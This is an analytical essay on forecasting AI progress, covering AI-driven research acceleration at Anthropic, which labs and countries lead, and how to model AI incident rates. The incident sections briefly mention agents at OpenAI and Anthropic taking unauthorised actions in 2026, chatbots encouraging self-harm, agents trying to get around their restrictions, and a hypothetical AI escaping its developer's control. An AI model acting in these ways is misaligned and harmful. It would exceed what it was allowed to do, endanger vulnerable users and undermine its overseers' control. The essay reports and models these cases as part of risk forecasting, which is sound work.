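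Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally and judged them only by this result would now favor Yudkowsky two to one. But both had thought gold unlikely, so both forecasts scored badly, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained far less, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

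Christiano had written in advance that if he lost the bet, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said the bet had little bearing on trend extrapolation, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. The bet also didn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on the problem. He added that neither bettor had thought carefully about it.

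In the same post, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and whether the 2024 result counted depended on how he defined "hardest". Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, which only a handful of contestants managed. But Christiano's rule treated problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 counted instead. This exception applied in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 did count as the hardest, and the gold-level models failed to solve it.

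Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find better tests. Yudkowsky offered claims he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end.

### When AI does the research

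AI could also change the trend by doing the research that improves AI. A simple equation gives the condition for this feedback to speed up. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a fixed amount of hardware, and E the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is:

g = aE^λ / S^β

Here a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

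While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more or better researchers. If effort rises in proportion to S, the equation becomes:

g = aS^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, each takes longer, and the burst of progress fades unless more human effort or hardware sustains it. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two months when λ exceeds β by 0.2, and 21 months when β exceeds λ by 0.2. The pace of progress therefore depends heavily on small differences between λ and β, which nobody has measured well.

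Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: how much research labour better AI supplies, how far labour can advance research when compute for experiments is limited, and how much progress the research produces. He thinks recent evidence strengthens the first link most. Compute shortages have not stopped progress from speeding up so far, but they could later. He concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than he had thought, but that it "could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without such an acceleration.

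### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of that evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

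The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

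Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold acceleration in AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. AI progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so software progress must be roughly two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers have also used up easy improvements faster than before, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report a figure of about twelve. Cotra writes that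 if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her median for transformative AI was about 2052.

Others had expected much less. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, but thought such a speed-up very unlikely and put the real figure at about 1.55. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave 8%. A doubling by 2026 makes the superforecasters' figure look low, though one company's benchmark scores are not conclusive. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was not surprised, because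 the companies had been saying much the same about themselves.

There are two serious challenges to the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so making progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only 2.5 times the labour if that compute also grows 2.5 times. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out more compute for experiments.

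The other challenge is from nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's speed-up has the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one, the large-scale training of reasoning models. OpenAI's progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, and nobody credited AI agents with that, since they were much weaker in 2024. This explanation fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view of the present, but the evidence for that view is mostly redacted.

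The dispute affects Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI to drive progress at twice the earlier rate. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

### What a median of 2050 means

In April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, the LEAP survey asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived in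 the year when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median year of 2047.

A forecaster who expects a breakthrough could hold these views. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate, meaning that each year it has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. A rate of about 2.1% a year gives a 79% chance of arrival before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2037 and three quarters before 2069. These figures are close to the experts' answers, although the model contains no information about AI.

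A forecaster who expects a trend crossing could hold the same views only if they also expected growth to slow. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed halves every nine months, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Over the 26 years from 2039 to 2065, it would rise by about 29 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grew threefold a year instead, it would rise by about 12 orders of magnitude over the same period, which is less than the gap between her anchors.

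Evidence about which forecaster reasoned correctly would come mainly from what happens before AGI arrives. The arrival itself would not settle the question, since both forecasters give every decade a substantial chance. If a compute threshold matters, each new level of compute that fails to produce AGI rules out some of the lower requirements, and forecasters should be able to say in advance which abilities will appear at which level. Under a constant hazard rate, ten years without AGI would leave the expected wait unchanged. Christiano's argument also implies that economic growth would rise well above its usual rate before the largest changes. He would be wrong if growth stayed normal until a single system transformed the economy within months.

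Feedback can be tested sooner. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at about twice the old rate. If the acceleration compounds, the rate should keep rising, perhaps to four times the old one within a year or two. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrow enough to distinguish a doubling from a quadrupling, so repeating the measurement in late 2027 could show whether the acceleration is compounding. METR would also need to publish how much compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments, because a rise in that compute could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

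## Can anyone forecast which company or country will lead?

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to record scores on its capabilities index, the ECI. The trend's 90% range for late November was 165 to 175, and Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, just inside that range. The forecast of the level was right, but nobody could have used the trend to predict which company would set the record.

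### Why rank is harder to forecast than level

Suppose two labs each gain 14 index points a year on average, and lab A starts 3 points ahead. Each lab's progress has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points a year (an illustrative figure), and the noise accumulates as in a random walk.

To find the lead, a forecaster subtracts one score from the other. The 14 points a year that both labs gain cancel out, leaving the original 3 points and the noise of both labs combined. After t years, the standard deviation of that noise is 4√(2t), so the chance that lab A is still ahead is:

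Φ(3 / (4√(2t)))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable falls less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Years ahead | Expected rise in the labs' average score | Standard deviation of that average | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that lab A still leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 3 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 28 | 4.0 | 3 | 8.0 | 65% |
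| 3 | 42 | 4.9 | 3 | 9.8 | 62% |

After three years, the typical error in the average is about an eighth of the expected rise, while the typical error in the lead is more than three times the lead. Having more rivals makes the leader even harder to predict. If lab A is 3 points ahead of four equal rivals, its chance of leading is 41% after one year and 31% after three.

Shocks that affect every lab equally would make a forecast of the level wrong without changing the ranking. For example, a chip shortage might lower every lab's score by 5 points.

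### What would make a lead grow

A lead lasts longer if being ahead helps a company progress faster. A better model can earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that companies with closed models may also gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback. Talent can help a leader too, but researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

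An advantage in compute widens a lead only if the advantage grows. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth explained all of the 14-point annual rise in the ECI, doubling a company's compute would add about 6 points. A company that always had twice its rival's compute would stay about 6 points ahead.

On the same assumption, and if training compute grew in line with spending, Anthropic would gain about 2.5 ECI points a year on OpenAI, because its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. An advantage of that size would raise lab A's chance of leading after three years from 62% to 86%. Better methods explain some of the ECI's rise, so the effect of extra compute is probably smaller.

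AI that helps to build AI could widen a lead much faster. The data site Globaia reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. If a rival kept gaining only 14, a 3-point lead would grow to 18 points within a year, and forecasters could be almost certain which company would lead. But rivals have AI too, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. The lead would widen only if AI helped the leader more than its rivals and the rivals couldn't copy whatever made the difference.

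Copying can also shrink a lead. If the trailing lab closes half the gap each year, with the same noise as before, Lab A's chance of leading falls to 60% after one year and 52% after three. But the standard deviation of the gap levels off at about 6.5 points instead of growing without limit. Catching up therefore makes it harder to forecast which lab will lead, but easier to forecast the size of the gap.

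### How often the lead has changed

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leading models up to June 2026, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

The record changed more often than the leading company did, because OpenAI frequently beat its own record. In Epoch AI's September data, the lead passed between companies nine times up to June 2026, and OpenAI held it on 86% of days. Globaia, using later scores, counts 12 changes by November.

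In the same data, for days up to June 2025, the leading company was also leading a year later about two thirds of the time. Every one of those cases was OpenAI. Whenever Anthropic or Google led, it was no longer leading a year later. Predicting that OpenAI would lead was a good forecast for three years, until Anthropic took first place in June 2026.

Some changes in the lead are smaller than the measurement error. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's analysis of leads up to that month shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, while the September data show Claude Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points.

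The leader also depends on the measure. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the order has changed dozens of times in three years, according to the bank MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026). The difference between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant.

Betting markets on the best model usually follow Arena. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the winners of Polymarket's monthly contracts. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. OpenAI won none, even though it had the top ECI score at the end of nine of the first ten months.

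GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 illustrates this disagreement. On launch day, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) asked whether the model would make OpenAI the undisputed leader again. GPT-5 led the ECI for 61 days, but Google won the August Polymarket contract, so someone who had judged GPT-5's abilities correctly could still have lost the bet.

### How well the betting markets have done

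Traders have been much less confident about who will lead in several months than about who will lead at the end of the current month. On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded Anthropic's odds at 97% for March, 57% for June and 48% for December. The June prices for all companies added up to 116%, so Anthropic's implied chance for June was closer to 49%. Anthropic won in both March and June.

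Traders also thought OpenAI would probably release GPT-5.5 by the end of April. OpenAI released it on 23 April but still did not win in June. To forecast the leader, traders had to forecast both when rivals would release their models and how much voters would like them.

To show skill, traders have to beat the simple rule that the current winner will win again. DeFi Rate's list of 15 monthly results gives this record for the rule:

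| Months ahead | Times the same company won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 |
| 3 | 8 of 12 |
| 6 | 2 of 9 |
| 12 | 1 of 3 |

The rule works well over one month but badly over six. These figures reflect only two changes of leader, so they are a rough guide to future turnover. Traders beat the rule in October 2026, when they correctly favoured Google although Anthropic had won in September. A fair test of their foresight would need many more forecasts made at least three months ahead, because a price of 97% a week before the deadline mostly reflects a ranking that is already public.

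Forecasting the winning model is harder than forecasting the winning company. Each Kalshi contract covers one model, and in three of the 15 months none of the listed models won. In two of those months, July and September 2026, Anthropic won on Polymarket with a model that Kalshi had not listed.

### The United States and China

The leading country has been far easier to forecast than the leading company. From March 2023 to November 2026, the company with the top ECI score kept changing but was always American.

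The gap in compute changes slowly because it depends on factories and buildings. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, partly because of export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 H100 equivalents in May, more than nine times as many.

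Satellite images show forecasters much of the next year or two of data centre construction. From these images and the time that earlier buildings took, Epoch AI projects that China's Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. The largest American site should have about 3.7 million by then, which would raise the ratio between the two to 26. Other Chinese sites could overtake Horinger. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt project that would need more chips than existing stocks can supply.

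Chinese chip production is also unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Combining the two 2028 ratios, Huawei's output of computing power could still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. A large change in smuggling or in American licensing could alter China's chip supply much faster than its factories can.

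The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in compute suggests. If a sevenfold difference in total compute meant a sevenfold difference in training compute, China would be about 15 months behind at a growth rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI's September scores put the best Chinese models much closer:

| Chinese model | Released | First American model with at least the same score | Months behind |
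|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 |

Chinese developers may be using compute more efficiently, learning from American models, or concentrating on the abilities that public benchmarks test.

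### Is the lag easier to forecast than the leader?

Researchers have mostly measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this lag roughly measures the gap between China and the United States, though some strong Chinese models are closed.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since 2023. It later found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, so someone who had expected no change would have been off by one month. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. By comparison, someone who expected the winner of October 2025's Arena contract to keep winning would have been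 wrong from February to September 2026.

Part of this steadiness comes from using the same method each time. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six. Measured by score, the gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months' progress at the usual rate.

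Results vary even more between tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, found the largest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind. The gap then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was only about three months behind.

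Over the next year, the lag is therefore easier to forecast than the leader, provided the question specifies the benchmark and the method. If the lag stays between 3 and 10 months, the public will be able to download a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 between February and September 2027. Developers of open models could break this pattern by keeping their best work closed. Interconnects also expects their progress to depend on whether they earn enough revenue to attract further investment. The actual gap could be wider than public comparisons suggest, because leading American companies do not release all of their best models.

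## Can an unpredictable event be restated as something predictable?

Nobody can reliably say which lab will lead in a year, but forecasters can say roughly how far open models will lag. Changing the question in a similar way might help with accidents. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether lab A will have a serious AI incident next year, meaning one in which an AI system does at least $1 million of damage outside the company. Past data contain little information about that single case, but they may contain more about these related questions:

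- **Rate.** How many serious incidents will all the leading labs have next year?
- **Size.** How much damage will the incidents do?
- **Condition.** How likely is an incident at lab A if it releases a certain product?

### From one lab to a rate

Suppose serious incidents happen independently of one another, at an average rate of two a year across all the leading labs. The Poisson model then gives the chance of exactly k incidents in a period:

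P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is the expected number of incidents in the period. The chance of no incidents is e^(−μ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). That chance is 63% over six months, when μ is 1, and 86% over a year, when μ is 2.

The total is easier to predict when events are common. With an average of 200 minor incidents a year, the number would fall within 14% of 200 about 95% of the time. With an average of two, anything from none to four would be unsurprising.

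To forecast incidents at lab A, the forecaster needs its share of the total. If lab A causes a fifth of all serious incidents, its rate is 0.4 a year and its chance of having at least one in a year is 33%. If its share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, that chance ranges from 18% to 55%. The total rate is also uncertain, because four incidents in two years give an estimate of two a year with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.

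Incidents may also cluster, as they did in 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions within a few months of each other. If incidents always came in pairs, an average of two incidents a year would mean an average of one pair a year, and the chance of at least one incident in a year would fall from 86% to 63%.

When forecasters start with a yearly chance, f, they can find the chance of at least one event in T years with the compounding rule, which the earlier Taiwan calculation also used:

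1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Adding is nearly correct over short periods, giving 5% over five years when the correct figure is 4.9%, but averaging is wrong over any period longer than a year.

People also tend to raise their estimates too little as the forecast period gets longer. Tetlock and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives 50% for five years and 60% for both ten and 25. At a constant risk, 50% in five years implies 75% in ten and 97% in 25. In their study, participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, which made rare risks especially hard to express, and 65% of all answers were zero.

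Uncertainty about the yearly chance lowers the long-run chance. If the chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the average is still 1%, but the chance over a century is 47%.

### What AI incident counts measure

A forecaster who wants a real rate for AI would probably start with the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But the number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

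recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share recorded doubles, the count triples even though each use has become safer.

The share of incidents recorded can rise or fall. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that journalists may also stop covering incidents as AI becomes routine. Editors' choices also affect the count. In his *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton describes 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. Many concern earlier events, and one large group came from his decision to search local news from Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database also revises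 past years, so a question about the 2026 total must specify the date on which the total will be checked.

The database's counts can be checked for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and their total mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the monthly counts and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, since companies must report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. From late 2020 to late 2024, incident counts were roughly flat and incidents per mile seemed to fall, though that decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

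The gap between counts and risk can be large. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, studied conversations in which Americans talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
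| All conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The risk per conversation had nearly halved, although someone who saw only the database would think the danger had grown sixfold. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell.

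New laws will not provide good public data on labs soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and very serious events, and do not require publication. For now, forecasters may be able to predict how many incidents the database will record but not how much harm AI will do.

### Why the average can stay unknown

Even a perfect forecast of the number of incidents would leave the total damage uncertain, because one incident can do more damage than all the others combined. Wars are the best-studied example. In the mid-twentieth century, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on deadly conflicts and found that the timing of wars fitted the Poisson model but their sizes varied enormously.

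Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, analysed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A new one began about every two years. Among the larger wars, the chance that one would kill more than x people in battle roughly followed a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the size at which the pattern begins, and a determines how quickly larger wars become rarer. Clauset's estimate of a is about 0.53, so about 30% of the wars that reach a given death toll above m also reach ten times that toll. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Human height isn't distributed this way, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else of the same age.

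When a is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average. The average size of past wars never settles as more wars occur, because sooner or later a huge one raises it again. The world's population does limit the size of a war, but then the average depends heavily on where that limit lies. Changes in risk are also hard to detect. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be clear evidence of a lasting change.

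Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a power law. If they do, and two incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, the median and the yearly chance below depend on how common larger incidents are. Both figures assume no upper limit on losses.

| Losses ten times as large are | Median loss | Chance of a loss above $1 billion in a year | Average loss if the limit is $100 billion | Average loss if the limit is $1 trillion |
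|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% as common | $2.7 million | 1.6% | $70 million | $150 million |
| 30% as common | $3.8 million | 5% | $270 million | $800 million |
| 40% as common | $5.7 million | 12% | $680 million | $2.7 billion |

The forecaster knows the exact frequency in every row, yet the average loss varies nearly fortyfold. Ten years of data would give about 20 incidents, too few to tell the rows apart. An insurer can avoid much of the problem by capping each payout. With a cap of $100 million, the average payout would be between $11 million and $26 million, though somebody would still have to bear the losses above the cap.

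Forecasters may also underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested AI models on forecasting how civilisations would fare in the strategy game Freeciv. If a model's forecasts were well calibrated, a civilisation's treasury would end up below the model's 10th percentile one time in ten. At the longest horizons, it did so about half the time.

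### Conditional questions and trees

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another happens. Suppose there is a 40% chance that lab A will release an agent that can spend customers' money without asking. A forecaster puts the chance of a serious incident at 30% if the lab releases the agent and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of an incident is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. Once the lab announces its decision, the forecast changes to 30% or 10%.

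A conditional tree adds further branches, such as whether the agent needs approval for large payments. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities along each path to the event, then adds the results to get the overall chance. The difficulty is choosing branches that matter. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would most change their forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which implied that the average question about 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That result measures how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and it is too early to know whether they would be right to do so.

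If lab A never releases the agent, nobody can score the 30% forecast. A betting market refunds the bets, and a tournament leaves the forecast out. When each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, only about one question in 20 can be scored, so forecasters can be badly wrong about what would follow from unlikely conditions for years without anyone noticing. Sempere points out a related problem with asking how likely a disaster is if nobody takes precautions. A high forecast may persuade people to take them, and then the forecast can't be scored.

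Organisers of conditional forecasts can choose a condition that is certain to resolve. In 2025 a group called Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 superforecasters and experts recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. The trial's result showed which of these estimates applied, but not whether they were accurate.

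### Why a condition is not a cause

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster with more than $1 billion of damage. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance. Its explanation for the gap was that Congress would pass the law so quickly only after a terrible shock, which would also make a disaster more likely, not that the pause itself would cause one.

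An invented example shows how misleading this can be:

| | Chance of a pause | Chance of disaster without a pause | Chance of disaster with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a shock (2%) | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Years without a shock (98%) | 0.1% | 6% | 3% |

A pause makes disaster less likely both in years with a shock and in years without one. But nine in ten pauses follow a shock, so the correct conditional forecasts of disaster are 55% with a pause and 7% without. If a government imposed a pause every year, the risk would be 4%, compared with 7.5% if it never did. A legislator who mistook the conditional forecasts for causal ones would vote against a law that cuts the risk nearly in half.

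FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make the decision. The company says this works only if one person decides, provides the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the choice. These conditions fit a grant-maker much better than Congress. FutureSearch sells this service, and its evidence is mainly its own reading of the forecaster's reasoning.

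Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes another approach, in which the AI makes a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI. This works only if the list includes the common causes that matter, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

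### How well AI systems make conditional forecasts

AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but few of the questions in that record were conditional. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an early report of parity with superforecasters, tested only unconditional yes-or-no questions. Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at these, and the institute is preparing a new test.

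Games let researchers score causal forecasts. In ForecastBench-Sim, they can load a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on to see what happens. A check on Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike real governments and companies.

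Randomised experiments offer a test closer to real decisions, because chance determines who receives the treatment. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that AI forecasts of measured effects were more accurate than always predicting no effect or predicting the average effect in other papers. Some of the tested papers could have been in the models' training data, but the result held after the study excluded the papers the models forecast best. Labs rarely randomise the decisions that matter most for safety, so this skill may not carry over to lab A.

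Forecasts about the same event also have to be logically consistent. The chance of an incident costing at least $1 billion can't exceed the chance of one costing at least $1 million, but AI systems often break such rules when they answer each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a second model to adjust related forecasts together, based on the reasoning behind them. This reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9%. The method does not yet cover conditional forecasts.

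AI models are much weaker at choosing which conditions to ask about. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed. When asked to name these questions in advance, the models matched them less often than a random shuffle would. This was true even for basketball games, where the models had already seen all the evidence behind the forecasts.

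*CruxBench* (2026) measures how far a prediction market's price moves when a question chosen by a model is answered. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking moments at random. On the same kind of scale, the question about lab A's agent would score about 0.046 bits.

### What restating loses

An insurer that covers every lab can set prices without knowing which lab will have an accident. A hospital that depends on lab A's model needs to know whether lab A will have one, and the accident rate across all labs is little help unless lab A resembles the others. Engineers need to know the cause, because stolen passwords and a disobedient agent require different safeguards. A government can't use a rate to decide which week to have its emergency team ready.

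Every rate also depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted as comparable. For their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues listed 21 potential nuclear powers in 1988 and 21 in 1997. Five of the 42 entries became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If each list had included all roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been just over 1%.

First-of-a-kind events have no past cases to count. Suppose no AI has ever escaped its developer's control and survived on its own for a month. If the yearly chance were constant, ten years without such an event would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above 26% a year. Even that limit is unreliable, because the AI systems of ten years ago could not have escaped and survived.

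Forecasters can instead predict the number of precursors to a disaster, such as attempts by AI agents to get around their restrictions. Labs may see dozens of these for every serious incident, which makes their number much easier to forecast. But the risk of disaster also depends on the chance that a precursor leads to one. With 50 precursors a year, the yearly risk is 39% if one in a hundred leads to disaster and 0.05% if one in 100,000 does. Counting precursors more carefully doesn't help forecasters choose between these two rates. Even after 200 precursors without a disaster, the chance per precursor could still be as high as 1.5%.

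The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the reply. Pakistan and North Korea both had visible weapons programmes before they declared themselves nuclear powers, so a forecaster watching for precursors would have identified them as candidates. But Iran, Iraq and Libya also had programmes, and none of them had declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. Precursors narrowed the list of candidates but did not show which of them would become declared nuclear powers.

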